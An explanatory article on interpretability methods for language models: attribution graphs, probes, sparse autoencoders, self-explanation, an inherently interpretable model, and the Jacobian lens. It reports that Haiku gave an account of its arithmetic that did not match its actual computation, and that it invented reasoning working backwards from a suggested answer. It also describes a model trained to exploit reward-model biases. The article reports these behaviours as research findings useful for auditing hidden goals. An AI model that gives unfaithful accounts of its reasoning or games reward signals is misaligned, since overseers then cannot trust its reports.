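Other groups can't repeat the experiments on Haiku without access to its weights, but they have applied the method to open models. A joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations describes work on GPT-2, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). One of the public tools also supports Qwen3 (4 billion).

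Gemma uses both Texas features and a shortcut on a similar question about Dallas, as Haiku does. Researchers found features in Llama that track where a clause ends, and changing them changed how the model continued an ambiguous sentence. The interpretability company Goodfire applied cross-layer transcoders to GPT-2 on sentences about the years of a war. Some features favoured later years only for a narrow range of starting years. One favoured even numbers after odd ones, which is not a sensible rule for this task.

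The review also describes a limitation that more accurate reconstruction might not fix. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using its geometry, but attribution graphs show many separate features for particular combinations of digits. The transcoder may reproduce the right sums while breaking up the structure that relates them. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model calculated 57 + 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general.

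### Probes and sparse features

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a chosen concept from a model's activations. It takes much less compute than an attribution graph, because collecting the activations takes one forward pass per example and the classifier is usually small. Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose concepts in advance. According to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, researchers have used them to find interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

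Neither method shows by itself that the model uses what it represents. In the sentence about Mary and John, a probe might detect from the vector at "store" that the scene is indoors, although the choice between the two names doesn't depend on that. Researchers could test whether this information affects the answer by changing the activations along the direction the probe found.

Larger sets of features can also be harder to use. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They also found that features became more specific as the transcoder grew. A researcher looking for one feature for a concept such as deception might therefore find only some of its variants.

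### Asking the model

Asking a model how it reached an answer requires no access to its internals, so this method can be used on models of any size. Ye and colleagues found that larger Gemma 2 models were better at naming the example that had helped them most, but this doesn't show that a model can describe its own computation.

Lindsey and colleagues compared Haiku's explanation of one answer with its attribution graph. Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95, then explained that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The attribution graph instead shows one path that estimates the sum at about 92 and another that uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5. The two paths combine to give 95.

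Interventions support this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, so the last digit changed but the rough size of the answer did not. Haiku's explanation describes a correct method of addition, and probably reflects the way people explain addition in its training data.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer can also mislead. In another case, Haiku was given a suggested answer to a calculation and worked backwards to invent an intermediate value that would produce it. Individual cases like these don't show how often a model's account is wrong, but they are a reason to test it, for example by changing whichever fact in the prompt the model names as decisive.

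### Models built to be interpretable

Developers can also build the explanation into the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model from Guide Labs. It learns to fill in masked tokens and can generate several at once. The team labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with about 33,000 concepts.

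Between the transformer and the final output scores, the model has a layer that separates known concepts from everything else. Each output score is then an exact sum:

score = contributions of known concepts + everything else

A user can change an answer by strengthening or weakening a concept directly. The sum shows how much each concept contributed, but not how the transformer below it computed which concepts were present. If Steerling answered "Austin" because of a concept for Texas, researchers would still need other methods to find out how the transformer got from Dallas to Texas.

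Madsen and colleagues trained models across a thousandfold range of computation and fitted curves to the results. They report that the concept layer has a small, fixed effect on how performance scales, and that their measures of interpretability improve with more computation. The curves predicted Steerling's validation loss to within 0.11 nats, an error of about 12% in the average probability per token. Steerling came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

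These results are evidence against the idea that interpretability requires greater trade-offs as models grow, at least up to 8 billion parameters. The team also extrapolates that the concept layer's share of the parameters would fall from 4% to less than 1% in the largest models. However, the interpretability measures mostly test how well the model separates and uses concepts, not whether someone could trace its full reasoning.

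### What can outsiders check?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, one of the methods Anthropic has developed for its own models. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives showing how each output would respond to a small change in each activation. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens averages an activation's effects on later outputs over many contexts to identify concepts the model is ready to put into words.

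Averaging makes the results more general, but it can hide effects that depend on context. If an activation raises a word's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the rest, its average effect is zero. The lens also covers only part of the computation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the concepts the lens finds to thoughts people can report, as opposed to automatic processing in the brain. If the comparison holds, most of what the model computes is outside what the lens is meant to show.

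Outside experts examined this work before publication. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, based their commentary on several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, and say that the report changed partly in response to their questions. Such review can expose weak arguments and suggest new experiments, but it is not a replication, which would require other people to run the method on the same model.

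Anthropic has published the equations for attribution graphs, many graphs of Haiku and the code for displaying them. Outsiders can test the method on open models, but they can't recalculate the graphs of Haiku without its activations, or check the estimate that a quarter of prompts gave satisfying results. That estimate also depends on the researchers' judgement.

Developers can test these methods on models whose flaws they know. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. For example, the model tended to add an extra rhyme about the task after writing a requested poem. Suppressing features related to the biases reduced the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. But the researchers knew what kind of goal to look for. They warn that their method could easily miss the relevant computation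 in a model with an unknown goal, so finding nothing suspicious would be only weak evidence that the model is safe.
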